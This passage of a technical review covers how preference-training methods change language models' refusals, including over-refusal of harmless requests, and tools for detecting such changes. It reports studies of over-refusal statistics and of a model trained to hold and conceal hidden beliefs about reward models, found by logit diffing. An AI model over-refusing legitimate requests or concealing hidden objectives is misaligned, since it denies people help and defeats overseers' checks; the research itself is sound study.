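Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are one layer's activations at the end of the preferred and rejected answers, and $w$ is the probe's learned weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $w \cdot h$ as the score, so the probe is in effect a tiny reward model on that layer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer, followed by the model's MT-Bench average.

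| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released assistant) | 76.6%, 4.84 | 84.4%, 6.33 | 89.0%, 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6%, 4.94 | 84.7%, 6.23 | 89.0%, 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6%, 4.59 | 84.6%, 6.62 | 89.1%, 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7%, 4.70 | 80.3%, 6.45 | 84.7%, 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9%, 4.70 | 78.6%, 2.12 | 85.4%, 5.41 |
| GRPO | 81.8%, 4.69 | 94.6%, 6.36 | 94.8%, 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2%, 4.70 | 95.8%, 6.31 | 97.0%, 7.28 |

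PPO and SimPO hardly affected probe accuracy, while GRPO and KTO raised it in all three models. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the methods change models' internals differently, and that a method's effect depends on the model family.

Probe accuracy, however, is a poor guide to answer quality. DPO and ORPO left Qwen with almost the same probe accuracy, but its MT-Bench average was two points lower after ORPO than after DPO. In every family, KTO gave the highest probe accuracy but a slightly lower MT-Bench average than the original assistant. A model's activations can contain information about which answer is better even if the model doesn't use that information to write better ones.

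The paper's explanations for these differences are also doubtful. It attributes KTO's result to loss aversion, meaning that KTO penalises bad answers more than it rewards good ones, but these runs used equal weights for the two. It suggests that DPO and ORPO do harm because they train directly on the difference between two answers. SimPO also trains on that difference, using the same pairs as DPO, but it left probe accuracy unchanged.

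Some of KTO's lead may come from the test data. According to the paper's appendix, each probe used the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, and KTO's version contains separately labelled answers instead of pairs. This difference can't explain the gap between GRPO and PPO, which shared a version. Testing every model on the same pairs would show whether the data contributed to KTO's lead.

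### Small dictionaries and loose thresholds

The study's third tool was the crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary used to compare the Gemma models. Sinha and colleagues sorted its latents by the relative length of their two decoder vectors and by the angle between them. A large angle means a latent's concept points in a different direction after training. They report that DPO rotated many shared latents, while ORPO weakened them.

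Several details make these results hard to trust:

- Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoder latents were dead, meaning that they never became active.
- In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as specific to the trained model if that model's vector was even slightly longer than the original's. The usual threshold requires it to be more than five times as long.
- The study also used sparse autoencoders, each trained on only 200,000 tokens. That is about 98 batches, fewer than the 100 over which the learning rate was supposed to warm up. The crosscoders for Gemma 2 9B used a thousand times as many tokens.
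- The paper gives the autoencoders' dictionary size as 4,096, but discusses latents numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132. The published settings may therefore not be the ones used.

Rotation also complicates any list of new concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that dictionary methods can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that now points in another direction. It recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses to test. Sinha and colleagues didn't switch latents on or off to see how the answers changed, and they describe their work as diagnostic, not causal.

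### Finding differences from answers alone

Researchers can also look for unexpected changes without any access to activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to propose differences and then test them:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers.
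3. Software groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "uses more tables". The method drops a group unless one model accounts for at least 65% of its differences.
4. Gemini then reads the two models' answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it decides which answer shows the behaviour more, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names.

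Each hypothesis gets two scores. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge finds a difference in the behaviour. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis. Earlier work combined the two scores as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), the same formula Findeis and colleagues use for the strength of a trait.

Kempf and colleagues keep frequency and accuracy separate because a rare but reliable difference can get a low combined score. They compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. The hypothesis that the preview uses more tables was 96.5% accurate, but its combined score was only 0.11 because it applied to 11.4% of pairs. The hypothesis that the preview uses clearer headings and sections was only 70% accurate, but it scored 0.35 because it applied to 87.4% of pairs.

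They then checked the first hypothesis by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These counts are strong evidence that the formatting changed, because they don't depend on a judge's opinion. But we can't tell from them whether preference training caused the change, since the two versions may differ in many other ways.

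The study compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. In that method, Llama 3.3 70B processes both sets of answers, and the autoencoder turns the model's activations into features. The features whose firing rates differ most between the two sets become hypotheses. Like the first method, this one needs only the text of the answers.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the language model reported the use of tables. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

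Both methods were less reliable when the differences were subtle. Average accuracy was above 87% on two deliberately fine-tuned models, but on the Gemini versions it was 63% for the language model and 72% for the autoencoder method. The differences produced by a short round of preference training may be closer to those between the Gemini versions.

### Why the prompts matter

Neither method found the change that researchers had planted in one of the models, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal such an assumption. Even on those prompts, fewer than 7% of either model's answers revealed one.

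A change in refusals could be missed for the same reason. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ordinary prompts are harmful, and training lowers the refusal rate on those 10 from 90% to 60%. Only about three pairs of answers would show the change, too few to stand out among thousands of differences in wording and layout. The jailbreak losses in Tülu 3 would be even harder to find, because few ordinary prompts are jailbreaks. Adding harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful would help, but a researcher who adds them has already decided to look for changes in refusal.

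*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach with stricter statistics. For each group of related prompts, a language model proposes one difference between the compared models' answers. A second language model uses that description to guess which of the compared models wrote each new answer. The researchers keep only the descriptions that help by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for the number tested.

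They didn't study preference training, but one of their examples shows what fixed tests can miss. After they edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, the model's scores on yes-or-no personality tests barely moved, but in longer answers it kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

In another example, the results depended on the prompts. Pope and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality, they confirmed none of 135 hypotheses about how the model had changed. When they asked it to finish sentences from Wikipedia, they confirmed about ten of 50, mostly that its answers had become vaguer or less accurate.

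A confirmed description may still be wrong in some details, because it may combine several differences, only some of which help to identify the model. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method examines typical answers, so it can miss rare or adversarial failures.

### Comparing token predictions

A model may become more likely to comply with a request while still refusing in every sampled answer. Comparing logits, the raw scores for the next token, can detect such a shift. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the researchers subtract the original model's logit for each token $v$ from the fine-tuned model's:

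$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Both models process the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts. At each position, the software records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then lists the tokens that appear most often in these records.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly into the model, and further training had taught it to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, one belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the tokens that gained the most at 12.5% of positions.

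A list of tokens can only suggest a topic. A reader who sees "chocolate" can't tell that the model adds it to unsuitable recipes, and a higher score for "sorry" could mean more refusals or just more apologies. Preference training also changes style, and those changes may make up most of the list. Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions differed most, and found mainly formatting, such as a heading in one version and bold text in the other.

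The method needs access to logits, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. The original, SimPO and DPO versions of Gemma 2 9B should meet both conditions. Running the method on harmful requests instead of web pages could show whether preference training made the first words of a refusal less likely.

### Testing what internal differences do

Newer crosscoders are designed to correct the bias towards shared latents that may have hidden SimPO's effects on Gemma. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved latent can help to rebuild only that model's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On artificial data with known concepts, this method found more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones.

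The method also works on models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, and found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening this latent switched the refusals on or off. This is good evidence that the latent affects refusals, but not that preference training created it, because the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and every later training stage.

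The number of reserved latents can't measure how different two models are, because the researchers choose it before training. Two nearly identical models would get the same number as two unrelated ones.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may be better suited to preference training. Ordinary crosscoders can miss a small change because it contributes little to the total reconstruction error. This version adds a second error term for the difference between the two models' activations, and only latents outside the shared part of the dictionary can reduce that term.

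Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, using about 200 million tokens. For each model, they examined the three latents with the strongest bias towards the fine-tuned model, and found some that could strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour. Simpler methods that don't need a dictionary did equally well. These models had also learned narrow habits, whereas preference training may make many small changes at once.

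### How the tools compare

| Question | Fixed benchmarks | Output diffing | Internal diffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it find unexpected changes? | Only in the behaviours tested | Yes, if the prompts bring them out | Yes, but with many false leads |
| Does it measure their size? | Yes, with enough questions | Roughly, for the prompts used | Not from counts of latents |
| Does it show cause? | Only in a controlled comparison | Only in a controlled comparison | It can show which latents affect an answer, if researchers alter them |
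| What does it cost? | Little to rerun, more to build | Two sets of answers and many calls to a judge model | Access to activations, and often 100 million tokens or more of training |

Altering a latent can show that it helps cause refusals, but not which stage of training changed it. Identifying the stage requires comparing checkpoints from before and after it, either with a benchmark or by diffing. Tracing the change to part of the data requires retraining, as in the label-swapping experiment by Movva and colleagues.

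Output diffing is cheap enough to use routinely. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for the 200 hypotheses in one comparison, not counting the cost of generating the answers. A developer could use it to find possible changes, then measure the important ones with a fixed test, such as Kempf and colleagues' count of tables.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that internal diffing could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Output diffing might have been enough, since the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations. Either method would have produced only a list of differences, and OpenAI would still have had to decide which mattered.

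## Trials of methods that try to keep refusals intact

A developer who finds that preference training has weakened a model's refusals can change the training data, the loss or the reward. Most of the remedies tried so far make models refuse harmful requests more often, but many also increase refusals of harmless requests.

### Why training on refusals causes over-refusal

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. They fine-tuned three Qwen and Llama base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful test prompts, but the refusal rate for harmless lookalikes rose above 20%.

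Their explanation starts from the effect of one training step. Training on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$ by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x',x)\, \mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the change in logits that the training example calls for. $\mathcal{K}$ contains the inner products of the two prompts' gradients, so it is large when the logits for both prompts depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The analysis covers only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

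Lu, Xu and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{K}$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and lookalikes had similar gradients, and this similarity barely changed during training. Each step that made the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt therefore did the same for the lookalikes. The probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% partway through training. The experiments used SFT, but preference training also changes shared parameters through gradients, so it probably spreads refusals in a similar way.

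One method adds a stage before refusal training that pushes apart the model's middle-layer activations for harmful prompts and for harmless lookalikes, which resemble them. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of OR-Bench lookalikes answered from 59% to 85%, while safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. Adding the same lookalikes to the SFT data instead left the OR-Bench figure at 59%.

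The extra stage lowered Llama's accuracy from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. Llama's answers after this stage also won only 46% of comparisons with those of the model trained without it.

### Changing the wording of refusals

The wording of the training refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains the danger. They trained base models by SFT on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

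| Safety answers in training | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless lookalikes answered (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Rationale, then statement | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Rationale only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

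Removing the stock refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal. A harmless greeting in its place did almost as much damage, so the problem is partly the repetition and not only the apology. This fits the gradient analysis, since identical openings make every safety example raise the probability of the same first tokens. A rationale that names the action gives the model something specific to learn about the request.

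Models trained on rationales alone answered plain harmful requests slightly more often, but did about as well as the others on four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful requests. Average capability scores were also close. Without the statement, Llama's MMLU score was 5.8 points lower but Mistral's was 4.3 points higher, so the difference may be noise.

The *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, compares two sources of refusals for DPO. The developers first used a human-written refusal as the preferred answer and the SFT model's own reply as the rejected one. This inflated the refusal rate and caused what they call catastrophic forgetting. They then used the system prompt to make the SFT model write the refusals, which they report avoided both problems.

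Their explanation is that the human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, so raising their probability required large changes to the model. The one printed example, a question about how to create a computer virus, suggests another reason. The human-written refusal is only a statement that the model can't answer for now, while the model's own refusal names the request. Based on Kim and Kim's results, refusals that name the request should cause less over-refusal, regardless of who wrote them. Rewriting the human refusals to name each request would help separate the two explanations.

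The report gives no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bilibili's own test, which has more than 300 prompts, has no safety category. On that test, DPO raised the average score from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3. The writing score rose by 0.124 points, while the knowledge score fell by 0.095. That fall is larger than the gains in instruction following, open questions and maths, though the developers call knowledge essentially unchanged.

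### Correcting feedback on justified refusals

User feedback can penalise a model for refusing correctly. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on WildChat conversations, using each user's next message as a judgement of the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, about 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

A language model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction. After dropping the neutral ones, Peng and colleagues had 186,000 rated answers, on a scale from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model estimates the probability that a rating $y$ exceeds each level, and its score is the expected rating:

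$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

For negative feedback, the language model also checked whether the user was complaining about a justified refusal. This check corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one (guessing would give 50%).

| Reward model | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, helping is right |
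|---|---|---|
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| With the refusal check | 90.4% | 72.0% |

The correction greatly improved the reward model's scoring of answers to harmful requests, where it had usually favoured compliance. But the share of harmless requests on which the model wrongly favoured the non-compliant answer rose from 3% to 28%. Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement, but a chat model trained on this reward could learn to over-refuse.

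A few changed labels had a large effect, as they did when Movva and colleagues relabelled arena votes. Such small changes can therefore repair a reward model's treatment of refusals, but they can also easily overcorrect it.

Peng and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, generating fresh answers during training. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. None of these benchmarks measures safety, so the trial doesn't show whether the correction protected refusals in the finished assistant.

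### Including harmless requests

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that refusal training needs harmless requests. The researchers trained SEA-Lion, an assistant based on Llama 3 8B, to avoid toxic answers in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They built prompts from posts on local forums. For harmful prompts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as the preferred answers and SEA-Lion's original replies as the rejected ones. For harmless prompts, they kept SEA-Lion's replies as good answers, with no rejected answers to pair them with.

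DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so DPO training used only the harmful prompts, while KTO could use both harmful and harmless ones. The tests contained 12,500 prompts of each kind.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
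| KTO | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

The last two rows show that the data mattered more than the choice between DPO and KTO. Without harmless prompts, the KTO model over-refused even more than the DPO model trained after the same SFT. With either method, a model trained without harmless prompts could lower its loss by refusing everything. DPO could also have used harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred over a needless refusal, but Lim and colleagues didn't test this.

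The toxicity figures are harder to interpret. After SFT, the rates of refusals and toxic answers add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the answers counted as both. The classifier may have labelled refusals as toxic when they repeated an offensive term. Lim and colleagues also claim in their abstract that they cut toxicity by 99%, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a cut of 83%.

On a leaderboard of general tests, SFT lowered scores by 2.9% on average, with or without KTO afterwards. KTO alone raised them by 2.1%. The comparison leaves out DPO, so it doesn't show whether the DPO model, which refused most harmless prompts, also lost other abilities.

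In an earlier study in six languages, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) mixed safety data with general preference data. They trained Cohere's Aya 23 8B on about 35,000 examples, 15% of which concerned safety. GPT-4 chose the preferred answer in each pair. SFT on the preferred answers cut harmful responses by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Adding DPO did improve general quality. The DPO model's answers beat those of the original model 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SFT alone.

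When Aakanksha and colleagues applied DPO without doing the extra SFT first, the model won only 48% of comparisons with the original and gave more harmful answers than the model trained with both. All the trained versions scored below the original in translation, which the training data didn't cover.

Human raters judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% of them harmful. The human raters' figure fell to 25.6% for the SFT model but was 30.5% for the model trained with SFT and then DPO, so adding DPO may have undone a little of the safety gain. The trial had no over-refusal test, so some of the overall improvement could have come from refusing too much.

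### Separating safety from helpfulness in the objective

An ordinary reward model has to express helpfulness and safety in one number. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two models instead. A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

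In practice, the algorithm maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit $d$ and lowering it while the cost is below. High helpfulness therefore can't offset an answer's harm as easily as it could with a fixed weight.

The limit applies to average harm, so very safe answers to most prompts can offset harmful answers to a few. A needless refusal is also scored as low in harm, so only the helpfulness reward discourages it, and that reward may score refusals incorrectly.

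SafeDPO brings safety labels into DPO without training a cost model. It swaps the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. Writing $m_\theta$ for the quantity inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta - \Delta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. After the filtering, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 when a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one and 0 when both are safe. The loss therefore requires an extra margin of $\Delta$ for safe-unsafe pairs and is the same as ordinary DPO for the rest. Because $h$ labels the answer and not the request, a refusal of a harmless request counts as safe.

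### Suan's change to the gradients

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue that training rarely reaches the optimum from which DPO was derived, so the size of each update matters more than the theoretical solution. DPO gives every pair the same starting weight of 0.5, even if the model already strongly favours the preferred answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.0025 only after the preferred answer's lead in log-probability has grown by 60.

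Their method, Suan, sets the weight from the model's current probabilities:

$$w = \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tau\big)$$

With the chosen setting of $\tau = 1$, the weight is 0.98 if the preferred answer trails the rejected one by 5, 0.27 if they are level and 0.0025 if the preferred answer leads by 5. Suan therefore almost stops training on safety pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which should limit over-refusal.

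A second term keeps the probabilities of both answers near their starting values. The full loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \log \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The second term pulls each answer's log-probability back towards its reference value with a strength of at most $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for $w$ implies that this pull can outweigh the preference term once the preferred answer leads by about 2. Ordinary DPO does not limit how far the preferred answer's log-probability can fall in this way.

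Unlike SimPO, Suan doesn't correct for answer length, so it may treat a pair with a short refusal and a long harmful answer as learned even if the model usually complies with the request.

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the method on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each one with SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then with preference training on about 27,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table averages results over the eight models, and its second column also averages over four sets of harmful requests. A language model judged helpfulness on three chat tests.

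| Training | Attack success rate (%) | XSTest lookalikes refused (%) | OR-Bench lookalikes refused (%) | Helpfulness (1–5) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.05 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.69 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 26.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.98 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 2.70 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.16 | 57.7 |

DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but both caused heavy over-refusal and lowered the quality of answers. Suan avoided most of these side effects and offers a better balance between safety and usefulness, although nearly twice as many attacks succeeded as with DPO. SafeDPO's low attack success rate is partly misleading because some of its models were barely usable. The Gemma 2 version, for example, scored only 1.55 out of 5 for helpfulness on Arena-Hard.

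The averages also obscure a drop in Mistral's accuracy on ARC, from 78.7% after SFT to 66.8% after Suan, compared with 72.8% after DPO.

The comparison may favour Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings using Llama's results on three tests that also appear in the final comparison, while the other methods used default settings. They also used the same learning rate for preference training as for SFT, which may have been too high for DPO. Tuning every method on tests outside the final comparison, then comparing them at the same attack success rate, would show how much of the advantage comes from Suan itself.

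### Why DPO strengthens refusals in some trials and weakens them in others

These trials used different kinds of models and data from the SORRY-Bench experiment by Razin and colleagues, which they seem to contradict and in which DPO more than halved one assistant's refusal rate. Razin and colleagues used finished assistants that already refused most harmful requests, and most of their preference pairs compared two refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa used models that had little safety training, and their data distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones.

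Likelihood displacement can occur in both cases. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma 2 with DPO, the preferred answers became much less probable, yet the model became safer and refused more harmless requests. The lost probability may have gone to other refusals, including short stock ones. If so, this is the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues call benign, at least for harmful requests, but it could still make the model less helpful.

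The remedy therefore depends on the cause. If most pairs compare one refusal with another, a developer can filter them, for instance by CHES score. If voters penalised justified refusals, the labels need correcting. If the data contain only harmful prompts, the developer should add harmless ones. Keeping the model closer to its starting version during training could help in the first two cases, but it would also slow safety training in a model that rarely refuses. KL-regularised training and ORPO gave mixed results for similar reasons.

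### Rewards based on a written policy

Developers can also avoid relying on raters' preferences about refusals, as in the rule-based rewards method that OpenAI described in 2024. Developers write a policy that sets out whether the model should comply, decline briefly or decline with sympathy for each kind of request. A language model checks each answer for simple features, such as whether it apologises, judges the user or gives prohibited details. Developers then add a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward during PPO.

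OpenAI combined safety and over-refusal into a single score that is high only if a model does well on both. Its rule-based model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback. The human-feedback model was very safe but refused too many harmless requests. The rules make it easier to specify the wording of refusals, but someone still has to decide in advance which requests the model should refuse.

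Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, rewards a model for the safety of its answer instead of for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal and safe general advice both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the advice scores 0.6. Their rewards are therefore 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the advice.

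OpenAI reported that this approach made models both safer and more helpful than refusal training did, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The refusal rate alone could be misleading for such a model, because replacing refusals with safe partial help lowers the rate without making the model more dangerous. The approach depends on the safety score reflecting subtle harm, because the helpfulness score will otherwise reward the model for giving dangerous details.

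### Which remedies have capability results

None of the trials of open methods above reports separate results for all five of refusals, jailbreaks, over-refusal, coding and truthfulness on the same trained models. The table shows what each trial covers.

| Remedy | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals written by the model (Index SLM) | No figures | No | No figures | Five categories |
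| Corrected user feedback (WildReward), chat model | No | No | No | Six benchmarks |
| SFT, then KTO with harmless prompts (Singlish) | Yes | No | Yes | General leaderboard |
| SFT, then DPO in six languages | Yes | No | No | Chat and translation |
| Suan | Yes | No | Yes | Chat, science, knowledge and diversity |
| Separating activations before SFT | Yes | No | Yes | Chat quality and five question sets |
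| Rationales without stock refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Six benchmarks, including maths |

Kim and Kim's trial has the broadest coverage, but it tested SFT rather than a preference method. Among the preference methods, Suan has the most complete results, but they don't include jailbreak tests. This is a serious gap, because most of the drop in Tülu 3's safety scores after DPO was on jailbreak tests.

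Most of these trials also taught refusals to models that had few, but a developer who tunes a finished assistant on general chat preferences needs to know whether a remedy preserves existing refusals. Peng and colleagues trained such an assistant with their corrected reward model. A direct test would give harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to three models: the assistant before this training, the assistant after it, and a version trained with the uncorrected reward.
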